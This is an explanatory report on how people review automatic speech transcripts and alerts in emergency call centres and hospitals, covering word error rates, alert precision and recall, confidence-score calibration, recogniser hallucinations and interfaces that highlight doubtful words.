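# Human review of automatic transcripts and alerts: confidence scores, review interfaces and over-trust

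## What people are asked to check, and how checks fail

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) software, called a recogniser, converts recorded or live speech into text. Emergency call centres, hospitals and police forces now use recognisers on staff conversations with callers, patients and witnesses. Other software then uses the text to write a record or to raise an alert about something in it, such as a threat or a cardiac arrest. Usually a person has to check the output before it is accepted. That person is called the reviewer, or the operator if they check it live.

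Carey (2026) reports in *Survey* that 42% of 911 centres (North America's emergency call centres) use, pilot or evaluate AI. The 740 emergency communications professionals surveyed named call transcription among the first tasks to use it for. Whether a reviewer catches a mistake depends a good deal on what information they receive and when.

### One call, from audio to record

The following call is invented, but working systems follow the same steps. A woman calls the emergency number at eleven at night and says, "My brother is outside shouting but he has made no threats tonight."

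The call-taker hears this once, partly obscured by the phone line and street noise. Nobody later in the chain will have better evidence. The call-taker can hear hesitation and fear in the woman's voice and can ask her to repeat herself.

Moments later the call-taker's screen shows the recogniser's version, "my brother he is outside shouting and he has made threats tonight". An article in Police1, a trade publication, describes such a screen in a product called Prepared. The software shows a live transcript, with automatic translation if the caller speaks another language, and fills in an incident summary from the transcript within seconds. The call-taker can check each line against what the caller has just said, but only by reading while also listening, talking and typing.

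A program called a classifier then uses the transcript to compute how likely the call is to belong to some category, here "threat of violence". It gives a confidence score from 0 to 1, and the software raises an alert when the score passes a set threshold. The operator doesn't see any of these steps. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, describes a similar system at the Emergency Medical Dispatch Center in Copenhagen. One neural network turned the call into text, a classifier predicted from the text whether the patient was in cardiac arrest, and the dispatcher got an alert with no explanation.

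In the invented call, the alert reads "threat of violence" and the word "threats" is highlighted in the transcript. Some centres send alerts to more than one person. CISA's *How Is AI Being Integrated into Emergency Communications Centers (ECCs)?* (2025), an overview from the US cybersecurity agency, mentions written keyword alerts for call-takers and a Tennessee county where keywords alert a supervisor, who can then monitor the call live.

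Here the operator can easily go wrong even when checking conscientiously. The operator doubts the alert, looks at the transcript and finds the word "threats". But the classifier computed the alert from that same transcript, so the two were bound to agree. In this example, the classifier correctly classified a wrongly transcribed sentence. The only independent evidence is the call audio and the woman herself.

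The operator then has to decide what to do. Ramos, in *Governing AI in emergency communications*, lists the human steps of a call as answering it, entering the information, setting the priority and dispatching an officer. The software changes what the person sees while taking those steps, but it does not have to change who takes them. In Copenhagen, the dispatchers were free to agree with the alert, disagree with it or ignore it. In the invented call, the operator raises the priority, and two officers set off expecting a violent man.

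The record comes last. On the blog of the vendor Motorola Solutions, Nogueira (2025) quotes a customer whose dispatchers like being able to paste the machine's summary of a call into the dispatch system instead of typing it. If the operator does that here, the false threat enters the file as though a person had heard it. A detective who opens the file a month later can trace the mistake only if the centre kept an audit trail, which stores the source, the machine's output, each human change, and who approved the result and when.

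*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes how hospitals use automatic transcripts to write clinical notes. A microphone picks up the consultation, a speech recogniser produces a transcript that marks who spoke, and a large language model (a program that generates text) turns the transcript into a draft note. The clinician reviews and approves the draft, and the note goes into the patient's electronic record. Drafting adds another opportunity for error, because the language model has to choose what to leave out and may add things that nobody mentioned.

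### Counting wrong words

A recogniser can get a word wrong in three ways, which *Qualitative Evaluation of Language Model Rescoring in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) defines by comparison with a reference transcript that a person has made. A substitution puts a different word in place of the spoken one. A deletion leaves a spoken word out, and an insertion adds a word that nobody spoke. The word error rate (WER) adds the three up and divides by the number of words in the reference:

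WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words actually spoken

The woman spoke twelve words. The recogniser inserted "he" after "brother", substituted "and" for "but", and deleted "no". Three errors in twelve words give a word error rate of 25%. The rate can exceed 100% because a recogniser can insert any number of words.

Calculating the word error rate requires a correct reference transcript, so nobody knows the rate for a live call while the call is going on. The rate a vendor quotes comes from other recordings that somebody had already transcribed correctly. The rate also counts every error equally. In the example, the extra "he" and the "and" are harmless, but the missing "no" reverses the meaning of the report.

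The problem is worse in a 200-word call. A recogniser that drops ten "ums" and "wells" but gets everything else right has a word error rate of 5%. One that drops only the "no" has a rate of 0.5%, which is ten times better, but its transcript would send officers to a man who threatened nobody. *Word Error Rate Definitions and Algorithms for Long-Form Multi-talker Speech Recognition* (2025) notes in passing that missing filler words have little impact, while a missing negation may change the meaning.

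Knowing that a transcript lost the word "not" isn't enough to tell how serious the error is. *SITAR* (2026) gives two examples about a meeting in which deleting "not" produces the same word error rate. The deletion reverses whether the speaker is free for lunch in one example, and whether the speaker will attend the meeting at all in the other.

*KeyASRBench* (2026) objects to the obvious fix, giving important words more weight, because nobody can say whether an important name should count 2, 5 or 10 times as much as a filler word across uses as different as subtitles and in-car controls. Instead, it has people mark the phrases that matter and checks whether the transcript preserves them. *Beyond WER* (2026), on medical dictation software, reports a negation error rate alongside the word error rate. This is the percentage of conversations in which at least one clinically relevant item has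 flipped, from "no fever" to "fever" or the reverse. Although a conversation with one flip scores the same as a conversation with five, the rate measures a kind of error that would worry a doctor.

Error rates also don't measure how hard an error is for the reviewer to notice. When the recogniser drops "no" from "he has made no threats tonight", the remaining sentence is good English, and nothing in it shows that a word is missing. Had the recogniser written "he has made no treads tonight", the operator would have noticed the odd word and still understood the sentence. O'Kane and colleagues observe that lost content is hard to find in clinical drafts too, because the reviewer has to recognise what is absent. They add that a fluent note with a serious error may get less scrutiny than a rough one.

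### Counting right and wrong alerts

An alert can be right or wrong, and so can the absence of one, which gives four possible outcomes. The invented counts below describe 1,000 calls, 40 of which really involve a threat.

| | Threat | No threat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| No alert | 10 | 900 | 910 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of alerts that are correct (30 of 90, or 33%). Recall is the share of real events that the system flags (30 of 40, or 75%). Specificity is the share of cases without the event that trigger no alert (900 of 960, or 94%). Medical papers call precision "positive predictive value" and recall "sensitivity". Precision and recall also apply to highlighted words in a transcript, where precision is the share of highlighted words that are wrong and recall is the share of wrong words that are highlighted.

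Two in three alerts are false despite the software's 94% specificity, because threats are rare here. The false alerts from the 960 harmless calls outnumber the correct alerts from the few calls that involve a threat. If the same software, with the same recall and specificity, were used on a line where 200 calls in 1,000 involve a threat, it would raise 150 correct alerts and 50 false ones, for a precision of 75%. Precision therefore depends on where the software is used as well as on the software itself, and a figure from one centre may not hold in another. Accuracy is an even worse guide, because software that never raised an alert would classify about 960 of 1,000 calls correctly, compared with 930 for the software in the table.

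Lowering the threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision, because more real threats and more harmless calls set off alerts. Operators see the false alerts on the screen and learn within a few weeks roughly how common they are. They don't see the ten threats that set off no alert, so they can work for years without learning the system's recall unless someone reviews the calls it didn't flag.

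### Three ways for a review to fail

A commission error is accepting or acting on machine output that is wrong. The operator who sent officers out to a violent man made this error. An omission error is missing something because the machine did not flag it, as when one of the ten silent threats is logged as a noise complaint. Under-reliance is ignoring machine output that is right, such as one of the 30 good alerts.

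Commission and omission errors are both usually blamed on automation bias, or "over-trust", the tendency to let machine output replace one's own checking. CNIL (2024), the French data protection authority, contrasts it with "aversion bias", in which people reject a system's suggestions on principle. The contrast is useful but doesn't cover every case. An operator who has seen two false alerts for every true one may dismiss the next simply because it is likely to be false, which is reasonable but will sometimes be a mistake. An operator who follows a wrong alert may not have believed it, either. The European Data Protection Supervisor points out in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that operators may hold back from overriding a system because they fear the consequences if it later turns out to have been right.

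Omission errors are especially hard to establish. If a caller speaks so guardedly that nobody would have noticed the threat, the operator missed it because the call was difficult, and the lack of an alert made no difference. To show that the lack of an alert mattered, researchers need to know how similar operators perform without the software, which is why the evidence on over-trust relies so heavily on controlled experiments.

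One operator can make all three errors in a single shift. At eleven at night the operator accepts the alert about the brother. At one in the morning a caller hints at a threat without using any of the expected words, no alert appears, and the operator logs a dispute between neighbours. By four, after six false alerts in a row, the operator dismisses the next one, which is genuine. It is hard to say whether this operator trusts the machine too much or too little.

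This makes simple totals misleading. Suppose two operators each override 60 of the 90 alerts in the table. One could override exactly the 60 false alerts, while the other overrides all 30 true alerts and 30 of the false ones, and so acts only on false alerts. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) suggests tracking both override frequency and the rate at which people detect errors. In this example, override frequency is close to meaningless without the error-detection rate.

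### Before, during and after

How much a reviewer can do about any of this depends on when the checking takes place.

A doctor with a draft note, or a police officer with a draft report, checks it before anyone sends it out or acts on it. They have minutes to do this, if their workload allows. The doctor was at the consultation and can compare the draft with their memory of it, and perhaps with a recording.

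The call-taker has only seconds to check during the call, and replaying one sentence means missing the next. APCO International, a professional body for emergency communications, says in a webinar notice that live transcripts and post-call summaries help with later review but often don't give call-takers what they need while time and attention are short. The call-taker's one great advantage is that the caller is still on the line. Asking "Did you say he has threatened you?" takes three seconds and would have corrected the error in the invented call.

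The EDPS regards real-time oversight as the most consequential kind because a person can still step in before the output takes effect, but only if the operator has enough time to react. According to its later checklist, allowing enough time might mean capping the operator's workload per shift and assigning no other tasks while they oversee the system. A call-taker cannot meet the second condition because they are also handling the emergency.

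A supervisor or auditor who checks afterwards can take hours if necessary and use everything the organisation has kept, including the recording, the transcript, the log of alerts and often the outcome. But by then it is too late to stop the officers from setting out. Nobody can replay every call, so reviewers have to work from samples. The checklist gives 10% of decision logs as an example of a sampling rate, and calls for samples that contain different kinds of outcome. The mix matters because a random tenth of the 1,000 calls in the table will contain, on average, one of the ten silent threats, while a sample drawn only from the calls with alerts will contain none, however large it is.

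Reviewers can check a transcript against the recording only if the recording still exists. O'Kane and colleagues note that clinical products vary in how they retain audio and transcripts, and that automatic deletion is preferred where appropriate. Deletion protects the patient's privacy, but it may leave a later reviewer with nothing older than the transcript to check the record against. If the record repeats the recogniser's mistake, it will match the transcript, and comparing the two will not reveal the mistake.

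## How a speech recogniser scores its own confidence

Many speech recognisers can attach a confidence score to each word, which may give a reviewer without the recording a clue to where the transcript is wrong. The recogniser computes these scores from the same numbers it used to choose the words, so whatever led it to choose a wrong word can also raise that word's score.

### From candidate pieces to a word score

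A recogniser first converts the audio into a series of numerical summaries, each covering a fraction of a second. It then writes the transcript in pieces called tokens, which can be whole words or parts of words. Every token comes from a fixed list, which had 5,000 entries in the recogniser built by Jia and Van hamme (2026), in *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR*. At each step the recogniser combines the audio with the text it has already written, and computes a raw score for every token on the list. A formula called the softmax turns the raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

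probability of a token = exp(its raw score) / sum of exp(raw score) over all tokens on the list

Here exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. In the call about the brother, the recogniser has written "he has made" and is scoring the next word. Suppose only three candidates matter, with raw scores of 4 for "threats", 2 for "no" and 1 for "treads". The exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7. Dividing each by this total gives probabilities of 0.84 for "threats", 0.11 for "no" and 0.04 for "treads". The recogniser writes "threats" and records a confidence of 0.84.

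The probabilities add up to 1 whatever the audio contains. A high value means that a token scored much higher than the others on the list, which can happen on a very bad phone line if the others were even less plausible. The calculation also takes into account the text so far, so a token can score well largely because it usually follows the words before it.

The softmax can also score correct tokens too low. Many recognisers use beam search, which keeps several partial transcripts going and then picks the one with the best total score. The winning transcript may contain a token that ranked only second or third at its own step. Jia and Van hamme point out that a second-ranked token can never have a probability above 1/2, or a third-ranked one above 1/3, so these tokens get low scores even when they are right.

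Reviewers see words, so the software has to combine the token scores into a score for each word. Suppose the recogniser has written "shouting" as two tokens, "shout" (0.95) and "ing" (0.60). The mean of the two scores is 0.775, the product is 0.57 and the minimum is 0.60. If the software highlights words that score below 0.7, it would highlight "shouting" using the product or the minimum, but not the mean, even though the recogniser's output is the same.

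Jia and Van hamme use the mean because it doesn't penalise long words and can be read as the expected share of correct tokens. The product is closer to the probability of the whole word, but every extra token lowers it. *Pisets* (2026), which describes a transcription system for lectures and interviews, compared the mean, minimum and product on OpenAI's Whisper recogniser. The minimum and product worked about equally well, and both worked better than the mean. Because transcription systems can combine token scores differently, a score of 0.8 from one may not be comparable with 0.8 from another.

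### When 0.8 means 80%

A confidence score can be good in two ways. Calibration is how closely the score matches actual accuracy. If a score is well calibrated, about 80% of the words scored 0.8 are right. Discrimination is how well the score separates right words from wrong ones, whatever its numerical level.

To measure calibration, researchers sort words into bins by score and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each bin weighted by the number of words in it. The maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap in any bin. Suppose a transcript has 900 words with an average confidence of 0.98, of which 95% are right, and 100 words with an average confidence of 0.80, of which 50% are right:

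ECE = 0.9 × |0.95 − 0.98| + 0.1 × |0.50 − 0.80| = 0.027 + 0.030 = 0.057

MCE = 0.30

The expected error looks small because most words are in the bin with the smaller gap between confidence and accuracy. The maximum error comes from the other 100 words, on which the recogniser was badly overconfident. The scores imply about 38 wrong words in the transcript (2% of 900 plus 20% of 100), but 95 are actually wrong.

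Suppose someone corrects the scores perfectly by changing every 0.98 to 0.95 and every 0.80 to 0.50. Both calibration errors fall to zero, but a reviewer who checks the 100 lowest-scoring words will check the same 100 words as before, find the same 50 errors and miss the same 45. Giving every word a score of 0.905, the overall accuracy, would also eliminate calibration error, but the scores would be useless for finding mistakes.

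Discrimination is measured separately. One measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen right word scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In the example, the AUC is 0.74 both before and after the correction. Another measure is the equal error rate, the share of wrong words accepted at the threshold where it equals the share of right words rejected. A lower rate is better.

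### Temperature scaling, and Whisper in noise

The usual way to correct an overconfident recogniser is temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by a number T before the softmax. With T = 2, the scores 4, 2 and 1 for "threats", "no" and "treads" become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the probabilities become 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. "Threats" still comes first, so the transcript stays the same, but the confidence in that word drops from 0.84 to 0.63. Engineers choose T using recordings with known transcripts, so that confidence matches accuracy as closely as possible.

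Applying one temperature to every word moves all the scores in the same direction and hardly changes their order. It also can't correct a recogniser that is overconfident about some words and underconfident about others, which is why Jia and Van hamme rejected the method for their own system.

Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, tested a more selective version on a medium-sized English Whisper model. They mixed 400 recorded sentences with speech-like noise at 29 levels, from +10 decibels (speech with ten times the power of the noise) to −18 decibels (noise with about 63 times the power of the speech). They then counted the wrong tokens that had a confidence of at least 0.7.

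These confident mistakes made up about 5% of all tokens in mild and moderate noise, down to −5 decibels. They rose to 8.1% between −5 and −10 decibels, 12.7% between −10 and −15, and 22.4% in the noisiest band. Accuracy started to fall quickly at around 0 decibels, well before calibration broke down. Whisper's scores therefore still reflected the increase in mistakes fairly well in moderate noise, but not in severe noise.

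Huo and colleagues trained one small network to detect tokens that were probably overconfident, and another to choose a temperature for each of them. Between −18 and −5 decibels, this cut the expected calibration error from 0.086 to 0.036. A simpler correction, with one temperature for each noise level, only reduced it to 0.082. The selective method also reduced the share of confident mistakes from 11.1% to 6.6%.

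Yet the equal error rate fell only from 28.8% to 27.8%. The method lowered many scores, but the new scores were not much better at separating correct tokens from wrong ones. One likely reason is that only about 30% of the tokens the first network flagged were overconfident mistakes, so most of the lowered scores belonged to other tokens. A reviewer using a fixed threshold of 0.7 would see more errors highlighted after the correction, but also more correct words. Raising the threshold on the original scores would have had much the same effect.

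In milder noise, between −5 and 0 decibels, the correction doubled the calibration error from 0.038 to 0.076, probably because Huo and colleagues had trained it only on the worst noise. They also used artificial noise that was fairly uniform. They excluded transcripts that were obviously invented, so the results leave out some of the worst mistakes a recogniser can make with high confidence.

Calibration still matters to an organisation that sets one threshold for all its sites, or that uses scores to decide which transcripts to send to people, because a score of 0.8 should mean the same on a quiet line as on a noisy one. But a vendor that advertises better calibrated scores hasn't shown that those scores will help a reviewer find errors.

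### Training a second program to score the first

To distinguish right words from wrong ones better, the score needs information that the softmax probability leaves out. A confidence estimation module is a separate program, usually a small neural network. It learns from transcripts with every word marked right or wrong, and predicts the chance that a new word is right.

Jia and Van hamme built a confidence module with about 400 adjustable parameters, against 70,000 to 100,000 in the modules they compared it with. For each token, it uses the raw score, the token's rank among the candidates, the summed scores of the tokens before and after it, and the four best scores at that step, which show whether other candidates scored nearly as well. The word version uses the word's total score, the worst rank of any of its tokens, the summed scores before and after the word, and its number of tokens.

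The table compares the word scores from the softmax with those from the module. Calibration errors are percentages, so the 0.057 in the earlier example would appear as 5.7%.

| Speech | ECE, softmax → module | MCE, softmax → module | AUC, softmax → module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean audiobooks | 1.67 → 0.35 | 17.91 → 8.17 | 0.931 → 0.899 |
| Noisy audiobooks | 2.54 → 0.64 | 24.76 → 5.58 | 0.926 → 0.891 |
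| Dinner-party conversation | 10.79 → 3.42 | 23.59 → 7.46 | 0.828 → 0.829 |
| Unfamiliar speech | 23.84 → 18.62 | 47.21 → 32.78 | 0.792 → 0.778 |
| Unfamiliar speech, module retrained on it | 23.84 → 2.27 | 47.21 → 12.15 | 0.792 → 0.891 |

On clean and noisy audiobooks, the module made the confidence scores much better calibrated but slightly worse at separating right words from wrong ones. Someone who compared the scores with and without the module on calibration alone would therefore choose the ones that are worse for finding errors.

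The unfamiliar speech came from Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' recordings, on which the recogniser got 45.8% of words wrong. A module trained on audiobooks helped little there. It became clearly better on both counts only after Jia and Van hamme retrained it on 20,000 Common Voice recordings. The good results in noise and at dinner parties also came after training on the same kind of speech. An emergency call centre would probably need a module trained on emergency calls, so somebody would first have to transcribe many of them correctly.

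Other researchers improve modules by giving them more detailed information from inside the recogniser. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive for Uncertainty*, distinguish errors caused by bad sound from errors where the sound was fine but the recogniser hadn't learned the word or the accent. They trained a detector for each and compared them with entropy, which measures how widely the softmax spreads its probability over the candidates. On clean recordings with unfamiliar content, their detector found 58% of the wrong words and entropy found 24%, at the same rate of false alarms. Errors on unfamiliar content are common wherever people say drug names and street names.

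Results are less encouraging when the microphone is across the room. In *Ask, Don't Guess*, Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi (2026) used meetings and dinner parties recorded with both distant and close microphones. They trained a scorer to predict which tokens would change if the recogniser were given the close-microphone recording instead. They set each method's threshold so that 70% of the tokens it flagged were wrong.

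At that precision, entropy detected between 4% and 18.5% of the wrong tokens, depending on the collection. The new scorer detected between 32.5% and 49.4% in three of the four collections, but only 10% in the fourth, where entropy detected 11%. The test counted only errors that disappeared when the recogniser used the close microphone, so it excluded names that the recogniser gets wrong in all conditions.

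### Why a deleted word has no score

The softmax gives a confidence score to each token the recogniser writes, so an omitted word has no score. In the call about the brother, the recogniser dropped "no" and wrote "threats" with a confidence of 0.84. The caller did say "threats", so that score could be 0.99 and perfectly calibrated, and the transcript would still reverse her meaning. The recogniser gave "no" a probability of 0.11, a weak sign of the missing word, but an ordinary word score doesn't show it.

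Published figures usually don't reflect this problem because researchers have to leave out deletions, the words a recogniser missed. Jia and Van hamme excluded them, as did Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025) in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*. Kuhn and colleagues aligned the output of nine recognisers with correct transcripts and found 7,489 deletions among 394,348 word pairs. Counting only the words that appeared in the recognisers' output, the nine systems' scores had AUCs between 0.68 and 0.87, and roughly half of the words they would highlight were wrong.

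A program has to go back to the audio to find deletions. Peng and colleagues trained a detector to distinguish missed speech from silence in the stretches of sound for which the recogniser wrote nothing. It raised false alarms on fewer than 1% of these stretches and found 56% of the deletions on average. It found 92% when part of the audio was missing, 46% in noise and only 24% in a room with strong echoes, which blur the boundaries between sounds.

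Peng and colleagues counted a word as deleted if the recogniser transcribed it from the clean recording but not from an artificially distorted copy, so a quiet "no" that the recogniser drops even from clean speech would not count. Parashar and colleagues similarly use the audio that the recogniser skipped to estimate how many words are missing before each token.

### Why invented text can score high

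A recogniser can also produce fluent text that matches nothing in the audio. Researchers call this hallucination. It differs from a mishearing, such as "treads" for "threats", which sounds similar to what the person said.

In *Measuring Local Acoustic Contribution in Speech LLMs via Word-Span Counterfactual Interventions*, Sailor, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much six speech recognisers depend on the sound of a word to identify it. They replaced single words in recordings with silence and measured how much less probable the original word became. For 33% to 49% of the correctly recognised words, depending on the recogniser, the probability fell by no more than half. When the recognisers transcribed the edited recordings from scratch, they still wrote 76% to 83% of the silenced words in the fifth that depended least on their own sound.

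Relying on surrounding words is usually useful, because people mumble and the context shows what they said. But it can also lead a recogniser to write words that nobody said. After "thank", for example, "you" is so likely that its softmax probability may be high even over silence, and each further word of a familiar phrase makes the next one even more likely. The confidence score then mostly measures how common the phrase is. Sailor and colleagues found no relation between this reliance on context and word error rate across their recognisers and recordings, so word error rate doesn't indicate how strong it is. They also caution that a recogniser may be using traces of sound from neighbouring words, and not only the wording.

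Silence and background noise are the clearest test, since the correct transcript is empty. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) tested OpenAI's Whisper models on 4,421 clips that contained no speech according to a separate speech detector. Every model produced text for every clip. Other experiments report lower rates. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites earlier work by Barański and colleagues in which Whisper's large model produced text for 40.3% of non-speech recordings. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), where "Whisper" refers to whispered speech, reports rates of 25% to 29% for three newer recognisers on noise. The recordings and settings differ too much to rank the systems, but none reliably returned an empty transcript.

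Much of the invented text consists of stock phrases. In the test with 4,421 clips, 53.6% of the large model's outputs exactly matched a phrase on a list of known inventions. But about a fifth of the outputs on clips with real speech also matched the list, because people do say things like "thank you". Deleting the listed phrases automatically is therefore safe only where the software has already detected that nobody was speaking.

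Invented text is much rarer in recordings of people talking. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts* reports that in 2024 Koenecke and colleagues found it in about 1% of Whisper transcripts, and more often when recordings had long pauses. About 38% of the cases were potentially harmful or misleading. At these rates, a service that transcribes 1,000 recordings a day would produce about ten transcripts with invented text, about four of them potentially harmful or misleading.

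For *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) ran seven recognisers on recordings of companies' earnings calls and kept 3,611 clips on which the recognisers disagreed most. Paid annotators then listened to the clips and marked any text that matched nothing in the audio. Between 21% and 44% of the transcripts contained such invented text, but these rates don't represent everyday use because the researchers chose difficult clips. On average, a recogniser's ten most common phrases made up 55% of its inventions, and many of them were short and harmless, such as "okay". A language model rated the severity of each invention. It rated more than 25% as seriously distorting the meaning, even for the recognisers with the mildest inventions. Some of these occurred in transcripts with a word error rate as low as 6.25%, or one error in sixteen words.

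Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026), in *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, then tested whether Whisper's own warning signs could have caught these cases. Whisper uses three values to decide whether to retry a passage: the average log-probability of the tokens, a measure of how repetitive the text is, and the probability that there is no speech. A simple classifier using all three reached an F1 of 23.6%. F1 combines precision and recall, and is high only when both are. Flagging every transcript would have given a higher F1, roughly 38%, since about 24% of Whisper's transcripts in the collection contained invented text.

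A detector that read the recogniser's internal states did far better, with an F1 between 62% and 66% in different tests. So the recogniser contains information about which passages it invented, but the three values it calculates capture little of it. This detector and two others, one based on measures of the text and one on a language model, all missed the same cases, about 12% of the total. In almost all of these, the recogniser had invented a single small word, such as "was". Jasiński and colleagues say such inventions are indistinguishable without the audio.

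### Recognisers built on language models

Many newer recognisers pass the audio to a large language model, which writes the transcript as it would any other text. This adds new kinds of failure. *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (2026) lists unwanted translation, endless repetition, the loss of long stretches of speech, and carrying out a spoken instruction instead of transcribing it. *HalluAudio* (2026) gives examples in which such models, asked to transcribe audio with no intelligible speech, produced detailed, grammatical sentences, though some models declined or expressed uncertainty.

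These recognisers still compute a softmax probability for each token, and engineers with access to it can build word scores as before. But *Large Language Model Guided Decoding for Self-Supervised Speech Recognition* (2025) warns that a language model's token probabilities are not calibrated, because of how developers train it. The model can also state its confidence in words when asked. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) stresses that these statements and the token probabilities are not interchangeable. A model can have well-calibrated probabilities and badly calibrated statements, or the reverse, and users normally see only the text. An organisation buying such a recogniser therefore needs to know whether the "confidence" on the screen comes from token probabilities or from the model's own statements, and which of them the vendor tested.

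Even with full access, the average token probability is a weak guide to whether a whole transcript is reliable. *Audio LLMs Know When They Can't Hear You* (2026) tested it on Qwen2-Audio, a language model that takes audio input. Classifying transcripts as reliable or unreliable by this average gave an F1 of about 66%, averaged over the two classes. A separate predictor that used the model's internal representation of the audio reached 81% in one setting and 78% in the other. That representation contained information about sound quality before the model generated any text, and some of that information was lost in the token probabilities.

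Which method works best also depends on the recording. Waldendorf, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Tsymbalov (2026) studied Qwen2-Audio and another model, Voxtral, in *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps*. They used a strict automatic rule to identify transcripts containing invented text. The rule missed over half of the cases people had identified, so their rates are probably too low. On speeches from the European Parliament, 1% to 6% of transcripts contained invented text, depending on the language. On ordinary phone conversations in English, the rate was 21% for Qwen2-Audio and 16% for Voxtral.

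Average entropy found 50% of Qwen2-Audio's invented transcripts and 34% of Voxtral's in the parliamentary speeches. Waldendorf and colleagues improved on this with detectors that measure how much weight the model gives to the audio and to the text it has already written. However, those detectors were trained on parliamentary speeches and did badly on the phone calls. For Qwen2-Audio, one of them flagged 76% of all phone transcripts, but only about a quarter of those contained invented text. Entropy alone flagged 38% and found 83% of the invented transcripts, and 45% of those it flagged contained invented text. Emergency calls are much more like those phone conversations than like speeches in parliament.

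## Showing low-confidence words to the person correcting a transcript

Transcription software can mark words with low confidence scores for the reviewer, much as a spellchecker marks misspellings. The marks are meant to help people find more errors, or find the same number faster, by showing them where to look. Researchers have tested several kinds of display since the early 2000s, and in most of the tests people found about as many errors in total with the marks as without them.

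### Ways to mark a doubtful word

The simplest display puts the same mark on every word that scores below a threshold. A graded display varies the mark with the score. In *On the Benefits of Confidence Visualization in Speech Recognition*, Vertanen and Kristensson (2008) underlined words in a colour set by each word's confidence c, with red at full strength and green and blue both equal to c. The line is pure red at c = 0 and pink at c = 0.5. Above 0.9 it is almost too pale to see, so a graded display also has a threshold in practice.

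Vertanen and Kristensson also marked possible missing words with underlined gaps. Their recogniser, an older design, divided the recording into slots and gave probabilities to the competing words in each slot and to the possibility that no word was spoken there. Each gap was 1 + 15 × (1 − c) pixels wide, where c was the confidence that the slot contained no word.

If that recogniser had transcribed the call about the brother and given a confidence of 80% that no word came between "made" and "threats", the reviewer would see a pale pink gap four pixels wide. The gap is easy to overlook, but a display that marks only words would not mark it.

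The software can also list other words that the recogniser considered. *Speech Error Correction*, a study of dictation software, compared four ways of fixing mistakes. Users were most successful when they dictated the words again or chose from a list of alternatives, and they found the list more satisfying even though it was not very accurate. A list also has trouble when the recogniser leaves out a word. In the earlier example, the alternatives to "threats" were "no" and "treads", and replacing "threats" with either doesn't produce "no threats".

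For people who can't look at a screen, the software can read the transcript aloud and slow down or beep when confidence is low. Nowrin and Vertanen tested both in *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors* (2025). They also suggest that software could adjust the threshold for each user by tracking which results the user corrects. Such a system would learn only from errors the user noticed, so it could settle on a bad threshold for someone who misses many errors.

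### Choosing the threshold

A threshold sets the cost of checking words against the cost of leaving errors in. Suppose the scores are well calibrated, checking a highlighted word costs k, and an uncorrected error costs L. A word with confidence c is wrong with probability 1 − c, so it is worth highlighting when

(1 − c) × L > k, which means c < 1 − k/L

The confidence threshold should be 0.9 if missing an error is ten times as bad as having to check a word, and 0.99 if it is a hundred times as bad, as it might be with drug doses.

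This calculation treats every error as equally serious, which can make the results badly misleading. Suppose the recogniser gave the wrongly inserted "he" in the call a score of 0.60, the wrong "and" 0.65, and "threats" 0.84. A threshold of 0.7 would highlight "he" and "and". This is a perfect result by the usual measures, because both highlighted words are wrong and every wrong word on the screen is highlighted. But the reviewer would fix two harmless errors and leave a report that means the opposite of what the caller said. A threshold of 0.9 would also highlight "threats". That counts as a false alarm because the caller did say "threats", yet it is the only highlight that might lead someone to replay the right part of the call.

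Researchers usually try different thresholds on transcripts with known errors. Kuhn and colleagues did this for nine recognisers on 90 three-minute English recordings and picked the threshold with the highest F1 for each transcript. The table gives the averages.

| Recogniser | Word error rate | Best threshold | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8% | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| AssemblyAI | 6% | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
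| Deepgram | 12% | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Google | 24% | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| IBM | 15% | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Rev AI | 8% | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Speechmatics | 5% | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| SpeechText.AI | 13% | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Whisper | 8% | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.54 |

Precision ranged from 0.41 to 0.55 and recall from 0.36 to 0.64. The best threshold ranged from 0.55 to 0.94 across recognisers, so an organisation that changes recognisers can't keep its old threshold. It also varied between transcripts from the same recogniser. For Whisper, the best threshold averaged 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.22. Kuhn and colleagues chose each threshold knowing where the errors were, so a fixed threshold on new recordings would probably give worse results than those in the table.

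If a 1,000-word transcript has 60 wrong words and the highlighting has a precision and recall of 0.5, the software highlights 60 words, of which 30 are wrong. The other 30 wrong words are among the 940 that aren't highlighted. A reviewer who reads only the highlighted words and fixes every error there finishes very quickly but leaves 30 errors in the text.

Highlighting also cannot show words missing from the transcript. These deletions made up roughly a sixth of all errors in Kuhn and colleagues' data, which would mean about a dozen more errors without a highlight.

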